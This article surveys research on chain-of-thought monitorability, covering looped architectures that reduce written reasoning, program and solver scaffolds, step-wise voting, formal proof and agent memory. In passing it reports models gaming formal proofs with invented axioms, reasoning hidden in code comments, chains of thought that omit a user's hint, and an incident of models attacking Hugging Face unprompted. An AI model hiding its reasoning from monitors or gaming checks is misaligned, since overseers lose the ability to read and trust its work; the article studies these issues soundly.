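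The red line was informal. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper signed by researchers from several laboratories, recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was a co-author, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

Pachocki replied that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". Some people then changed their minds, including Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He had called the report very bad if true, but now thought the increase in opaque serial depth was only minor. A researcher who posts as xuan had already compared moderate looping to stacking a few more layers, but said that looping equivalent to about a hundred passes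 per token would be different. Mowshowitz's account includes both Larsen's and xuan's comments.

Every transformer does most of its computation outside language, since dozens of layers run before each word. Looping, which Kahn's article describes as leaving part of the model's chain of thought outside natural language, modestly lengthens the computation before each word, by Pachocki's figure. A model with twice the depth of GPT-4 still has to write down intermediate results in a calculation with thousands of dependent steps.

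Several critics were less worried about Astra than about its successors. Greenblatt's main fear is that developers will keep adding loops until a model does almost all its reasoning in activations. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research pointed out that OpenAI can now increase the recurrence massively. Others told Kahn that rival companies would probably copy the technique and take it further. A recent attack gives these critics reason to care about written reasoning. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone telling them to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to reconstruct what had happened.

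#### Why did Astra's text become less informative?

OpenAI attributes the decline to Astra's greater intelligence. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI alignment researcher, ruled out architecture changes as the cause. Korbak also said that control over the reasoning text increased during Astra's reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. Across a few model generations, he said, this control correlated closely with capability without a written chain of thought.

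Raschka likewise sees no evidence against the loops and offers a simpler explanation for the shorter text. A better model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs to write less. Within the GPT-5.6 family, the smaller model Luna uses 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody concludes from this that Sol is less interpretable.

This is a good objection to judging a model by the length of its text. A chain of thought that leaves out three failed attempts still contains every step that led to the answer. But a text can also get shorter because the model does more between written results, and then the reader loses steps. No-CoT capability can distinguish these two cases, while length alone cannot. The institute's estimate of 30 minutes suggests that Astra does more per pass. If contamination explains that estimate, Raschka's account becomes much more convincing.

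Mowshowitz doubts that general ability is the whole explanation, because monitorability fell further than the trend in earlier models suggested. He calls the unexplained part "dark matter". He considers the loops, changes in training, and accidental pressure from OpenAI on the reasoning text as possible causes. A departure from a trend across a few models is weak evidence for any particular cause, but it is some evidence that something besides general ability changed.

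Later research from OpenAI leaves open the possibility that the loops helped Astra reason without a chain of thought. Wang, Low and colleagues, including Korbak and Pachocki, found in November that some architectural changes do improve this kind of reasoning. Their finding is compatible with Korbak's statement if the loops in Astra had only a small effect, and Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has conceded a small effect. Measuring it would require training two models that are identical except for the loops and comparing what they can solve without writing their steps. At Astra's scale, only a company that can afford to train such a model twice could do this.

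## Handing steps to programs, checkers and many short calls

Scaffolds leave the network unchanged and move part of the work outside it. A small problem shows how three of them do this. A tank holds 50 litres of water. Every morning a gardener takes out 12 litres, and every night rain adds 5. On which morning will the gardener first find less than 12 litres?

In an ordinary chain of thought, a model would write down the level for each morning: 50, 43, 36, 29, 22, 15, 8. The answer is the seventh morning.

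*To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) divides such tasks into planning (extracting the quantities and stating how they relate) and execution (working through the plan to an answer). When a program or solver executes the plan, the model only has to write it. If software instead splits the problem into many short calls, the model still executes the plan, but only one small step at a time.

### A program for an interpreter

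When asked for a program, the model might write this:

```
water = 50
morning = 1
while water >= 12:
    water = water - 12 + 5
    morning = morning + 1
answer = morning
```

A Python interpreter, the software that runs such programs, carries out the loop and returns 7. The model doesn't have to work out the levels in between, and the program would be the same length even if the tank lasted 7,000 mornings.

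Two groups proposed this in November 2022. In *PAL* (program-aided language models), Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) used Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, Codex solved 65.6% with written reasoning and 72.0% with programs. The arithmetic in these problems is easy, since about half the numbers are between 0 and 8. Gao and colleagues then replaced one number in each problem with a random number of up to seven digits. Codex solved 23.1% of the new problems with written reasoning and 61.2% with programs. In 16 of the 25 cases they examined, the model had written nearly the same reasoning for both versions, so its errors in those cases were in the arithmetic rather than the plan.

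On the original problems, repeated attempts produced much of the same gain. When the model tried each problem 40 times and the software took the most common answer, written reasoning reached 78.0% and programs reached 80.4%.

*Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) addresses repetitive calculations, in which a model's small errors soon add up, while a program needs only a few lines for the loop. Programs raised accuracy by an average of about 12 percentage points across eight sets of mathematical and financial questions. The gain was largest on financial reports, where the numbers run into the millions. On one such set, Codex's accuracy rose from 40.4% to 64.5%, and GPT-4's from 58.2% to 74.0%.

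An interpreter would run the tank program just as well if `water` and `morning` were called `a` and `b`. But when Chen and colleagues had the model use such names, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.6% to 60.2%, and when it had to write a single equation, accuracy fell to 45.8%. Descriptive names and separate steps must therefore help the model while it is writing, which means the program is still a chain of thought for the model.

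The interpreter can't repair a bad plan. Chen and colleagues went through 198 wrong answers to questions about financial tables. In 47% the model had put a wrong value into a variable, in 33% the logic was wrong, and in 15% both were. (The other 5% were probably right answers that the benchmark marked as wrong.)

### Code and prose under a token limit

Since a loop takes so little text, code ought to suffer less than prose when tokens are limited. *Broken Chains* (Su, Purushothaman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1. The models had to reason only in code, only in prose comments, in both, in an ordinary chain of thought, or not at all. The researchers first measured each model's unrestricted token use in each condition, then allowed it 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of that number on problems from AIME, a US high-school math competition.

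Gemini's results fit the expectation, but Grok's do not. With 30% of its usual tokens, Gemini solved 43% of the problems in code and none in prose. With 50%, it solved 47% in code and still none in prose. Grok solved 90% in either format with 30% of its usual tokens, and with 10% it did slightly better with an ordinary chain of thought (83%) than with code (77%). Mixing code and prose never gave the best result for any model.

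Su and colleagues suggest that unfinished code still conveys its purpose, because half a loop still indicates repetition. But in the code condition they took the answers from the program's output, and a program cut off mid-loop usually won't run. A simpler explanation is that an interpreter did the arithmetic in the code condition but not in the prose condition. The token limits may also have differed, since 30% of a model's usual code need not be as many tokens as 30% of its usual prose.

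Su and colleagues' most surprising result is that a shortened chain of thought can be worse than none. At the 50% limit, DeepSeek solved 53% of the problems when it answered directly and 17% when it reasoned in text. They propose that unfinished reasoning misleads the model. The model may also have run out of tokens before stating an answer, and they don't report how often that happened. The percentages all fit a set of 30 problems, in which case DeepSeek solved 16 directly and five with written reasoning. That gap is too large to dismiss, but smaller differences in the study may be due to chance.

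### A translation for a solver

A program specifies how to calculate the answer. For a solver, the model instead writes down the conditions that the answer must satisfy. If the answer is morning $n$, the water must be below 12 litres on that morning and not on the one before:

$$50 - 7(n-1) < 12, \qquad 50 - 7(n-2) \ge 12$$

The solver searches for a whole number that satisfies both and returns 7.

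*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) presented this division of labour as a way to make reasoning faithful. A language model translates the question into a symbolic form, and a deterministic program computes the answer from it. *Logic-LM* (2023) adds a third stage, in which a language model or a fixed set of rules turns the solver's output back into ordinary language. It guarantees faithfulness only "as long as the problem formulation is correct".

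Newer systems try to meet that condition by repairing the translation. In *SymbolLKG* (2026), the model writes code for Z3, a widely used solver. If the code fails to run, the system returns the error message to the model, which tries again until the code works or time runs out.

This loop can find only mistakes that produce an error message. Suppose the question asks about the morning level, but the model uses the evening level, after the rain. The first condition becomes $50 - 7n < 12$ and the second $50 - 7(n-1) \ge 12$. The solver returns 6 without an error, because 6 is the correct solution to the wrong conditions.

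*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists this brittleness among the main weaknesses of solvers, along with information that can't be expressed in symbolic form and searches that grow exponentially with the size of the problem. One remedy it describes is to translate the question several times and take the most common answer. That removes occasional errors, but it won't help if the model misreads "morning" the same way every time.

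*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested two strong models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 303 logic problems written in ordinary language. The models had to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In one version of the test, they had to translate the premises first and prove the conclusion separately. GPT-5 sometimes invented an extra axiom while writing the proof, which can be detected by comparing the proof with the earlier translation. DeepSeek-R1 mistranslated premises at the start, and its later steps were consistent with the mistranslation, so comparing the two stages could not expose the mistake.

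Kim and colleagues call this behaviour "formalization gaming". The term fits the invented axioms better than the mistranslations, which may be ordinary misreadings. In both cases, Lean correctly accepts a proof that doesn't answer the original question.

### Many calls that each see one small state

In the third scaffold, the model rather than an interpreter does the calculation, one step per call. Software starts a fresh call and gives the model the rule and the current state, for example "morning 3, 36 litres". The model replies "morning 4, 29 litres", and the software starts the next call with only the rule and that line. Because the software carries the state between calls, no call has to search a long text for it.

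Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, studied an early version of this at Anthropic, more to help the reader than the model. Their model split a question into subquestions. For example, the question of whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore became two subquestions about when each band formed. In one condition, the model wrote and answered the subquestions in one continuous text. In the other, called factored decomposition, it answered the subquestions in separate calls that didn't include the original question, then combined the answers in a final call.

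| Measure, averaged over four sets of questions | Ordinary chain of thought | Subquestions in one text | Subquestions in separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer (percentage points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

The last row shows that separate calls can reduce the influence of a user's opinion about the final answer. A call that sees only "When was the band Paramore formed?" cannot be swayed by that opinion. The question-and-answer format alone did not protect the model, which lost even more accuracy when it wrote its subquestions in one text. A second bias, in which every worked example in the prompt had the answer A, barely affected any of the three methods, so separate calls may not help against every kind of influence.

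Radhakrishnan and colleagues interpret the middle row as a gain in faithfulness, because the answer depends more on the written steps. That dependence is also a weakness, because a call that receives only the last line cannot detect an error in it. If one call in the tank problem writes 39 litres for morning 4 instead of 29, the later calls will subtract correctly from 39 and arrive at morning 8. *LEAD* calls this a "no-recovery bottleneck" in its full title.

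### Why voting on each step stops errors from compounding

Since every call is short and has one right reply, software can repeat a call several times and choose a reply by vote. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used this method to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The model was gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. Each call received the current position and the previous move, and returned one move and the resulting position. The software repeated each call until one reply had three more votes than any other.

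Suppose each reply is right with probability $p$, and all wrong replies agree with one another, which is the worst case. A reply wins when it leads by $k$ votes. For every sequence of votes in which the right reply wins, there is a mirror image in which the wrong one wins. The two sequences contain the same votes apart from the $k$ that make up the lead, so the first is $\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k$ times as likely as the second. The chance that the right reply wins is therefore

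$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

and the chance that it wins all $s$ steps is this number to the power of $s$.

With $p = 0.999$ and no voting, the chance of making 1,048,575 correct moves in a row is about $10^{-456}$. Voting with a lead of three cuts the error rate per move from one in a thousand to about one in a billion. The table shows the resulting chance of solving the whole puzzle.

| Accuracy of a single reply | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 | Lead of 8 |
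|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | practically 0 | 34% | 98.9% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 97.6% |

Errors still accumulate over the steps, but each extra vote in the required lead divides the error rate by roughly the same factor, so the lead has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At 99.9% accuracy, a lead of three takes just over three replies per move. Voting on complete solutions would not work, because almost none would be right. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the computation needed rises exponentially with the number of steps between votes.

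In the actual run, all 1,048,575 moves were correct.

The calculation assumes that wrong replies are independent. In a preliminary test, two runs over the same 10,000 steps had no wrong step in common, but some positions in the full puzzle were harder, and step 10,241 took 18 votes. In the wrong replies that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model reads the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end, takes disk 14 for the top disk when it is disk 2, and moves disk 13 onto it. If that mistake had been more common than the right reply, voting would have made it more likely to be chosen. A step that the model gets right 40% of the time has only a 23% chance of winning with a lead of three, and one such step is enough to ruin the solution. *LEAD* found that errors do cluster on a few hard steps, so this may be the more serious limit in practice.

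To make shared mistakes rarer, the software discarded every reply that was longer than 750 tokens or had the wrong format. About one in a thousand short replies was wrong, compared with about one in ten of those above roughly 700 tokens. The software also rejected any position that didn't contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. So an ordinary program did part of the checking, although the model chose every move.

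### Who divides the problem?

Meyerson and colleagues, not the model, decided that each step would be one move. They also put a complete procedure into every prompt, which was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it in place. They did this to separate executing a plan from the insight needed to find one, and they note that models most often suggest this procedure themselves. The prompts in *LEAD* also include solution strategies.

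This help probably matters a great deal. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also split the puzzle into smaller parts, but their model began to fail at around 8 disks. At the error rate of gpt-4.1-mini's short replies, a run with one move per call and no voting would complete the 255 moves for 8 disks about 77% of the time, and the 1,023 moves for 10 disks about 36% of the time. Small steps and a given procedure could thus account for success at 8 disks, while a million moves would be hopeless without voting. (The two studies used different models, so the comparison is a rough one.)

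In a second, smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues let the model decide how to break up the task. One call split a multiplication into two simpler problems and a way to combine their results, other calls voted on the split, and the system then repeated the process for each part. With enough votes, it solved all its problems with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. This is better evidence that a model can organise its own work. But schoolbooks already explain how to break up a multiplication, and a code interpreter can do the whole calculation with one line of code.

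Voting works only if the right step is fairly likely and no wrong step is more likely. A search problem can fail this condition even when each step is simple. In the River Crossing puzzle, a boat trip may be legal and look sensible but lead to a dead end ten trips later. A call given only the current position can't detect the dead end, and a majority of such calls may confidently choose the wrong trip. Software could keep track of dead ends and return to earlier positions, but someone would have to write the search procedure.

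Other problems can't be reduced to a small state that one call passes to the next. To judge whether a novel's ending is convincing, a reader may need most of the novel, and a summary has to leave out details before anyone knows which ones matter. Splitting up even a simple question can lose necessary context. Radhakrishnan and colleagues report that their model sometimes wrote subquestions that nobody could answer without the original question, then repeated them without fixing them. Chen and colleagues suspect that programs are a poor choice for questions that depend on common sense, where there is little to calculate.

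Meyerson and colleagues leave open how many important problems cannot be divided, or take too much computation to divide. The million moves show that a small model can execute a very long plan if someone supplies it in pieces, but they are not evidence that the model could have found the pieces for an unfamiliar problem.

### Are such traces faithful by construction?

The phrase "faithful by construction" comes from work such as that of Lyu and colleagues. Radhakrishnan and colleagues point out that this work did not explicitly measure faithfulness. There is little to measure once the program is written, because a reader knows exactly which operations lead from its first line to the answer and could repeat them by hand. If someone changes the first line of the tank program to 60 litres, the interpreter must return 8. By contrast, the model that Kang and colleagues tested often ignored such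 a change in its written addition.

In *Correct but Incomplete*, Richards, Sanz-Cruzado Puig and Mccreadie recommend executed steps for this reason. They gave six models questions with the right answer presented as a user's guess, then read 180 chains of thought in which the guess had turned a wrong answer into a right one. Depending on the model, 90% to 100% of the chains didn't mention the guess, and 36% to 59% of those were logically valid, so a careful reader would have found nothing wrong with them. Richards and colleagues argue that traces of tool calls and calculations provide at least a lower bound on faithfulness, because the recorded steps did take place.

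"Lower bound" is the right description because running the program is often the least interesting part. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, the question lists chairs, potatoes, onions and fridges, among other things, and asks how many vegetables there are. The program has a table with two potatoes, a cauliflower, a lettuce, a cabbage and two onions, and it adds up the numbers. The sum of 7 is easy to follow, but the main part of the reasoning was deciding which items count as vegetables, and the model did that before the interpreter started.

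The model's reason for choosing a program is just as hidden. Suppose the user remarks that the answer to the tank problem is probably 6. The model may then write a loop that checks the evening level, which gives 6. Every line of the program contributes to the answer, and a reader can find the mistake, but the program doesn't mention the remark that led to it. Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards in this way from a user's figure for a cosine, and writing the calculation in Python would not have prevented it.

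A model can also write a program but still do the calculation itself. Python ignores comments, so a model could work out the result in a comment and end with `answer = 7`. This program would run without error, and its trace would be faithful in the strict sense, but the trace would be a single step that doesn't show how the model got 7. Chen and colleagues found that their model sometimes reasoned in comments, so they made it less likely to write `#`, the symbol that begins a comment.

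*SymbolLKG* claims a level of interpretability "fundamentally unattainable through standard neural Chain-of-Thought prompting alone". This is fair for the solver's part of the work but too strong for the whole path from question to answer, because the language model still translates the question and *SymbolLKG* mainly checks whether the translation runs. A symbolic translation does make errors easier to locate. For example, someone who doubts the answer to the tank problem can compare two short conditions with the question.

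With short calls, the software also records exactly what each call received, so a reader knows that nothing else from earlier calls could have influenced it. This guarantee is partial because the model still writes an ordinary chain of thought inside each call, which may not reflect its computation.

### Formal proof

In mathematics, a checker can confirm that a result is correct without relying on the model's written reasoning. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with the company's model Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was written in 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it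 as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Lean checks only the finished proof, so the theorem would be just as certain if Claude's chains of thought had been unfaithful, unreadable or full of errors. A checker like this also removes a common cause of failure for the model, because once Lean has accepted an intermediate result, later calls can use that result by name without repeating or rechecking the argument.

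For the Riemann hypothesis, the translation problem that Kim and colleagues describe remains, but it is small enough for people to manage. The models in their study had to invent a formal version of every premise. The Riemann hypothesis is a short statement about a function that mathematicians defined long ago, so experts can read the formal version and confirm that it matches the original. Lean can also list the axioms a proof depends on, which would reveal an invented one.

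But the certificate confirms only that each step follows from earlier ones. It doesn't show how anyone found the proof, including which ideas Claude tried first or gave up. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a second version, which proves the same theorem in 76,000 lines, also passed the checks. The first version is more than 200 times as long. Readers depend on participants for an account of the search. Alpöge, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), describes guiding the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end.

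## Keeping notes, state tables and earlier reasoning

Unlike a theorem that Lean has accepted, most of what a model writes down during a task can go out of date. This matters most for agents, which are language models that work in a loop. The model issues a command, such as a web search or a file edit, software runs it and returns the result, and the model decides what to do next. Each round is called a turn, and a long task can take hundreds. Before each turn, the software determines how much of the earlier text the model can read again.

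### What the next turn receives

Suppose an agent looking for a bug reasons that the fault must be in the parser or the cache. It opens the parser, finds nothing wrong and replies, "Parser is fine, checking the cache". The software can pass this on in several forms.

| What the software passes on | What the model can no longer read |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the reasoning | Nothing |
| Commands, results and replies | Plans, rejected ideas and conclusions that appear only in the reasoning |
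| Commands and results | The replies as well, with any notes in them |
| A table of the current state | How the state came about, and anything the table has no column for |
| A summary | Whatever the summary leaves out |
| The latest few turns | Everything older |

In the second and third cases, the model can often work out the missing conclusions again from the results. In the last three, the facts may be gone, such as the secret word in Hangman.

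Developers of agents don't fully control whether a model sees its earlier reasoning. They can keep or edit the visible messages, but the server that runs the model determines whether earlier reasoning returns with them (Wisznia, Groba Alonso and colleagues, *Think or Remember*, 2026). The standard chat format of the Qwen3 models removes it. DeepSeek-v4-Flash keeps it only while the model is using tools, according to *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026). OpenAI's Responses API, the interface through which developers call its models, keeps the reasoning in encrypted form, so the model can continue from it but developers and users cannot read it.

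### The file-lock experiment

An agent could benefit from writing out its reasoning, which gives the model more computation before the current action, and from keeping that reasoning, which gives the model notes for later actions. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) measured these two effects separately.

Their agent manages three log files and a report. Each file is in one of two folders and is either locked or unlocked. The agent has to move every unlocked log file to the archive, never touch a locked file, and make sure the report is locked at the end. It issues one command per turn for up to eight turns. The first message lists whether each file is locked. After the second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job flips the lock of a random file and announces which file changed, but not whether it is now locked.

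If beta.log starts out locked and the job switches its lock state after the second and sixth commands, the file is unlocked between the two switches and locked afterwards. The agent can work this out from the history or use a turn to check the file.

Mouseli and Moayedi tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, which can either reason before a command or issue it directly. In all conditions, the commands and their results stayed in the prompt. The table shows how often an attempt to move or delete a file targeted a locked one. The last column comes from longer runs with sixteen turns and seven flips.

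| Reasoning at each turn | Also kept from earlier turns | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3-8B, sixteen turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Nothing | 22.8% | 15.2% | 28.5% |
| Yes | Nothing | 1.9% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| Yes | Replies | 2.3% | 3.7% | 4.8% |
| Yes | Replies and reasoning | 1.4% | 3.4% | 1.7% |

In the eight-turn runs, reasoning before each command lowered Qwen3-8B's rate by 20.9 percentage points. Keeping the reasoning as well lowered it by another 0.5 points, which could be chance. In the sixteen-turn runs, keeping the reasoning had a clearer effect, but keeping only the replies had no effect.

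The violation rate measures only part of what the models lost. Qwen3-8B wrote about 8,300 characters of reasoning per turn when the software had deleted its earlier reasoning, but only about 3,600 when it could read that reasoning. Without it, the model probably had to work out many of the same conclusions again, which is the mild form of loss to the model. Qwen3.5-9B completed the whole task more often when its reasoning was kept (65% of runs, compared with 53%), largely because it locked the report before the end more often. The title *Computation, Not Memory* therefore describes the violations better than it describes the whole task.

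Keeping earlier reasoning also helped when the agent could not reason at the current turn. Across 400 saved decisions, it reduced violations from 5.25 to 1.25 per 100 decisions for Qwen3-8B and from 9.75 to 1.25 for Qwen3.5-9B. Part of the reduction came from caution, since agents that kept their earlier reasoning also attempted fewer moves.

### Why a correct state table was not enough

Guo and colleagues' solver took over both the tracking and the choice of moves. Mouseli and Moayedi came closer to separating the two. They inserted different texts just before the command in 400 saved prompts for each model, including a correct table of every file's lock and location.

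| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B: violations | Qwen3.5-9B: violations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 43 attempts (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
| A row of dots as long as the model's reasoning | 27 of 58 (47%) | 21 of 53 (40%) |
| Reasoning from a different run | 23 of 28 (82%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Correct state table | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

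With the table, Qwen3-8B's violation rate fell, but the number of violations rose from 21 to 32 because the model attempted more than twice as many moves. It answered questions about the locks almost perfectly but still often moved files that the table listed as locked.

The violations in the eight-turn runs help explain this. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, 112 of its violations involved log files. In 106 of those, the last stated value was "locked" and the background job had not changed it since. The model therefore mostly failed to apply the rule to a fact already in its context, rather than losing track of a change, and a table of facts cannot fix that.

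The experiment is a harsh test of state tables, because the model had to act right after reading one. A practical scaffold would let the model reason after reading the table, which Mouseli and Moayedi did not test. In Serval's counter experiment, stating the true count in each message repaired every run, but the model only had to add one to that count. A table seems to help most when the right action follows directly from it.

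### Reasoning from the wrong history

Mouseli and Moayedi also tested whether the agent acts on its written reasoning. They made pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one file was locked at the start, had the model reason about each prompt, and then swapped the reasoning between the two.

Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 pairs when it had its own reasoning. When that reasoning was replaced with the reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs, even though the prompt still listed the file as locked. It moved the file about as often, in 45 pairs, when the file was actually unlocked. Qwen3.5-9B behaved similarly. When the background job had flipped the file's lock status once before the decision, swapping the reasoning still changed what Qwen3-8B did but had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B.

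When Mouseli and Moayedi changed only the statements about the lock in the reasoning, the move changed in just one pair. The move apparently followed the plan in the text rather than the individual fact. This may also be why Kang and colleagues saw a different reaction to their altered sums, since a single wrong number conflicts with the text around it, while a complete argument for the wrong history is internally consistent.

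This is good evidence that the written reasoning influences the action, so the reasoning is useful to someone monitoring the agent. But the evidence doesn't show how the model arrived at the plan.

### Notes that go out of date

A note that was correct when the model wrote it can be wrong two turns later. Mouseli and Moayedi selected 75 histories per model in which an earlier reply correctly described a file as unlocked, then added an announcement that a background job had flipped its lock status. Acting without reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 of the 75 cases when its notes were in the prompt and in 10 when they were not. In another 75 histories, where the note described the file as locked and nothing had changed, keeping the notes instead reduced unsafe moves from 19 to 3.

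Reasoning at the current turn made both models respond more to the announcement, but Qwen3-8B still moved the locked file in 21 of the 75 cases. In all 21, the background job had already flipped the same file once, and the model may have mistaken the new announcement for the old one. Mouseli and Moayedi therefore labelled each announcement with its place in the sequence, such as "Event after command 4", and added a sentence explaining that each was a separate event. In a rerun, these changes reduced the unsafe moves from 26 to 13. The labels didn't state whether any file was locked, so a scaffold can help just by making the record easier to read.

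Both models are small and come from one developer. More importantly, every announcement and result stayed in the prompt. The agent sometimes had to repeat its reasoning, but it never lost access to any facts. The results therefore can't show how much earlier reasoning matters once the software starts deleting or summarising the history.

### Measurements on larger agents

Developers of larger models report bigger benefits from keeping earlier reasoning between turns. In November 2025, the Chinese company MiniMax (2025) published results for its M2 model on five tests, with and without this earlier reasoning.

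| Test | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Tau² (customer service with tools) | 87 | 64 |
| BrowseComp (hard-to-find facts on the web) | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| GAIA (questions for a general assistant) | 75.7 | 67.9 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 69.4 | 67.2 |

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5 show smaller gains. Its *GPT-5 prompting guide* recommends the Responses API because reasoning persists between tool calls. The Decoder reports that switching to it and passing on the earlier reasoning raised GPT-5's score on a Tau benchmark from 73.9% to 78.2%. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* reports an improvement of about 3% on SWE-bench.

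Both companies used these figures to promote their own interfaces, and MiniMax gives no margins of error. A model that has learned to work with its earlier reasoning in view may also do badly without it simply because the situation is unfamiliar, which may partly explain MiniMax's largest differences. This would affect the Qwen3 models less, because their standard format removes earlier reasoning.

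*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that keeping earlier reasoning raised the scores of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B by about 3–5% on BFCL, a test of tool use over several turns. Mouseli and Moayedi found hardly any effect for the same 8B model in short runs, so the difference must come at least partly from the task.

Wisznia and colleagues found that dropping earlier reasoning can either lower or raise performance. On a version of HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, it lowered four models' scores by between 9 and 23 percentage points. On ScienceWorld, a text game about simple science experiments, it raised the number of tasks that gpt-oss-20b solved from 3 to 20 out of 88.

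Their examples suggest why. The model sometimes repeated old reasoning it could see, along with the action that had followed, but had to state its plan afresh when it couldn't see that reasoning. This resembles the self-conditioning Sinha and colleagues observed, in which errors in the record led to more errors. Carrying an entire history into new tasks also hurt performance. Qwen3-8B solved 17 of 96 new ScienceWorld tasks when it kept everything from the preceding ones, and 30 when it started fresh.

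Results are also mixed in conversations. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* tested Qwen3.8-Flash in role-play, emotional support, persuasion and bargaining. Keeping earlier reasoning lowered the average outcome in the first three and improved it in bargaining. A plan made several turns ago may no longer suit what the other person has said since.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* warns that the Responses API drops stored reasoning if a developer changes earlier messages in a conversation. The answers can then get worse, and the model may use extra tokens to repeat work.

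### What deleting text costs

Deleting text doesn't always save computation. A server can reuse its KV cache only up to the first change in the text, because the activations after that point depend on what came before them. Removing a block of reasoning spares later tokens from attending to it, but the server then has to reprocess the answer that followed the block.

Wisznia and colleagues calculate when the two costs are equal. Suppose the server can reuse the activations of text the model wrote, $H$ tokens come before the reasoning, the reasoning takes up $r$ tokens, and the answer after it takes up $a$. Keeping the reasoning is cheaper as long as the model processes fewer than

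$$L^* = \frac{a}{r}\left(P^* + H + \frac{a+1}{2}\right)$$

further tokens. $P^*$ is the length of text at which attention costs as much as all the other work on a token. For Qwen3.6-27B it is about 124,000.

When 2,000 tokens of reasoning follow 20,000 tokens of history and come before a 7-token answer, $L^*$ is about 504, so deleting the reasoning soon saves more compute than it uses. If a 4,000-token command follows the reasoning instead, $L^*$ is about 292,000, and keeping the reasoning will usually take less compute.

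A sliding window, which keeps only the latest few blocks, can be the worst choice. In recorded ScienceWorld runs, keeping the latest five blocks of reasoning cost about four times as much as keeping them all, because the server had to reprocess everything after the deleted block each time the window moved. These calculations hold the model's text fixed, but a real agent may write more or less when its history changes.

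### Summaries and selective forgetting

Long tasks can produce more text than fits in a model's context (the text it can take in at once), and the software then has to discard some of it. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of doing this, using an agent based on DeepSeek V4 Flash on WorkBuddyBench, a set of coding, office, security and web tasks. On 40 of these tasks, the agent averaged 67.5 points with its full history.

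| What the agent kept | Average score | Change in tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding window of 5 | 56.4 | +56% |
| Sliding window of 10 | 62.1 | +5% |
| Sliding window of 20 | 68.7 | +7% |
| Periodic summary, shorter interval | 60.5 | +17% |
| Periodic summary, longer interval | 70.2 | +26% |
| SAM, an external memory | 65.9 | −29% |
| CoMem, an external memory | 44.2 | −60% |

The shortest window used the most tokens, which suggests that the agent had to redo work it had lost. Both summary settings also increased token use. With so few tasks, a difference of two or three points means little. But all eleven published methods in the comparison, including the two external memories, scored below the full history. Eight of them did use fewer tokens.

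The average also hides large differences between domains. With the longer interval, summaries raised scores on coding and web tasks by more than 10 points each but lowered them on office and security tasks. This may be because a summary that suits one kind of task leaves out information that another kind needs.

Wang and colleagues also deleted the reasoning but kept every command and result. On a set of 80 tasks, deleting all of the reasoning raised the average score from 62.7 to 71.8. Most of the gain came from security tasks, which rose from 44.2 to 67.4, and web tasks, which rose from 58.5 to 68.5. Coding scores stayed the same.

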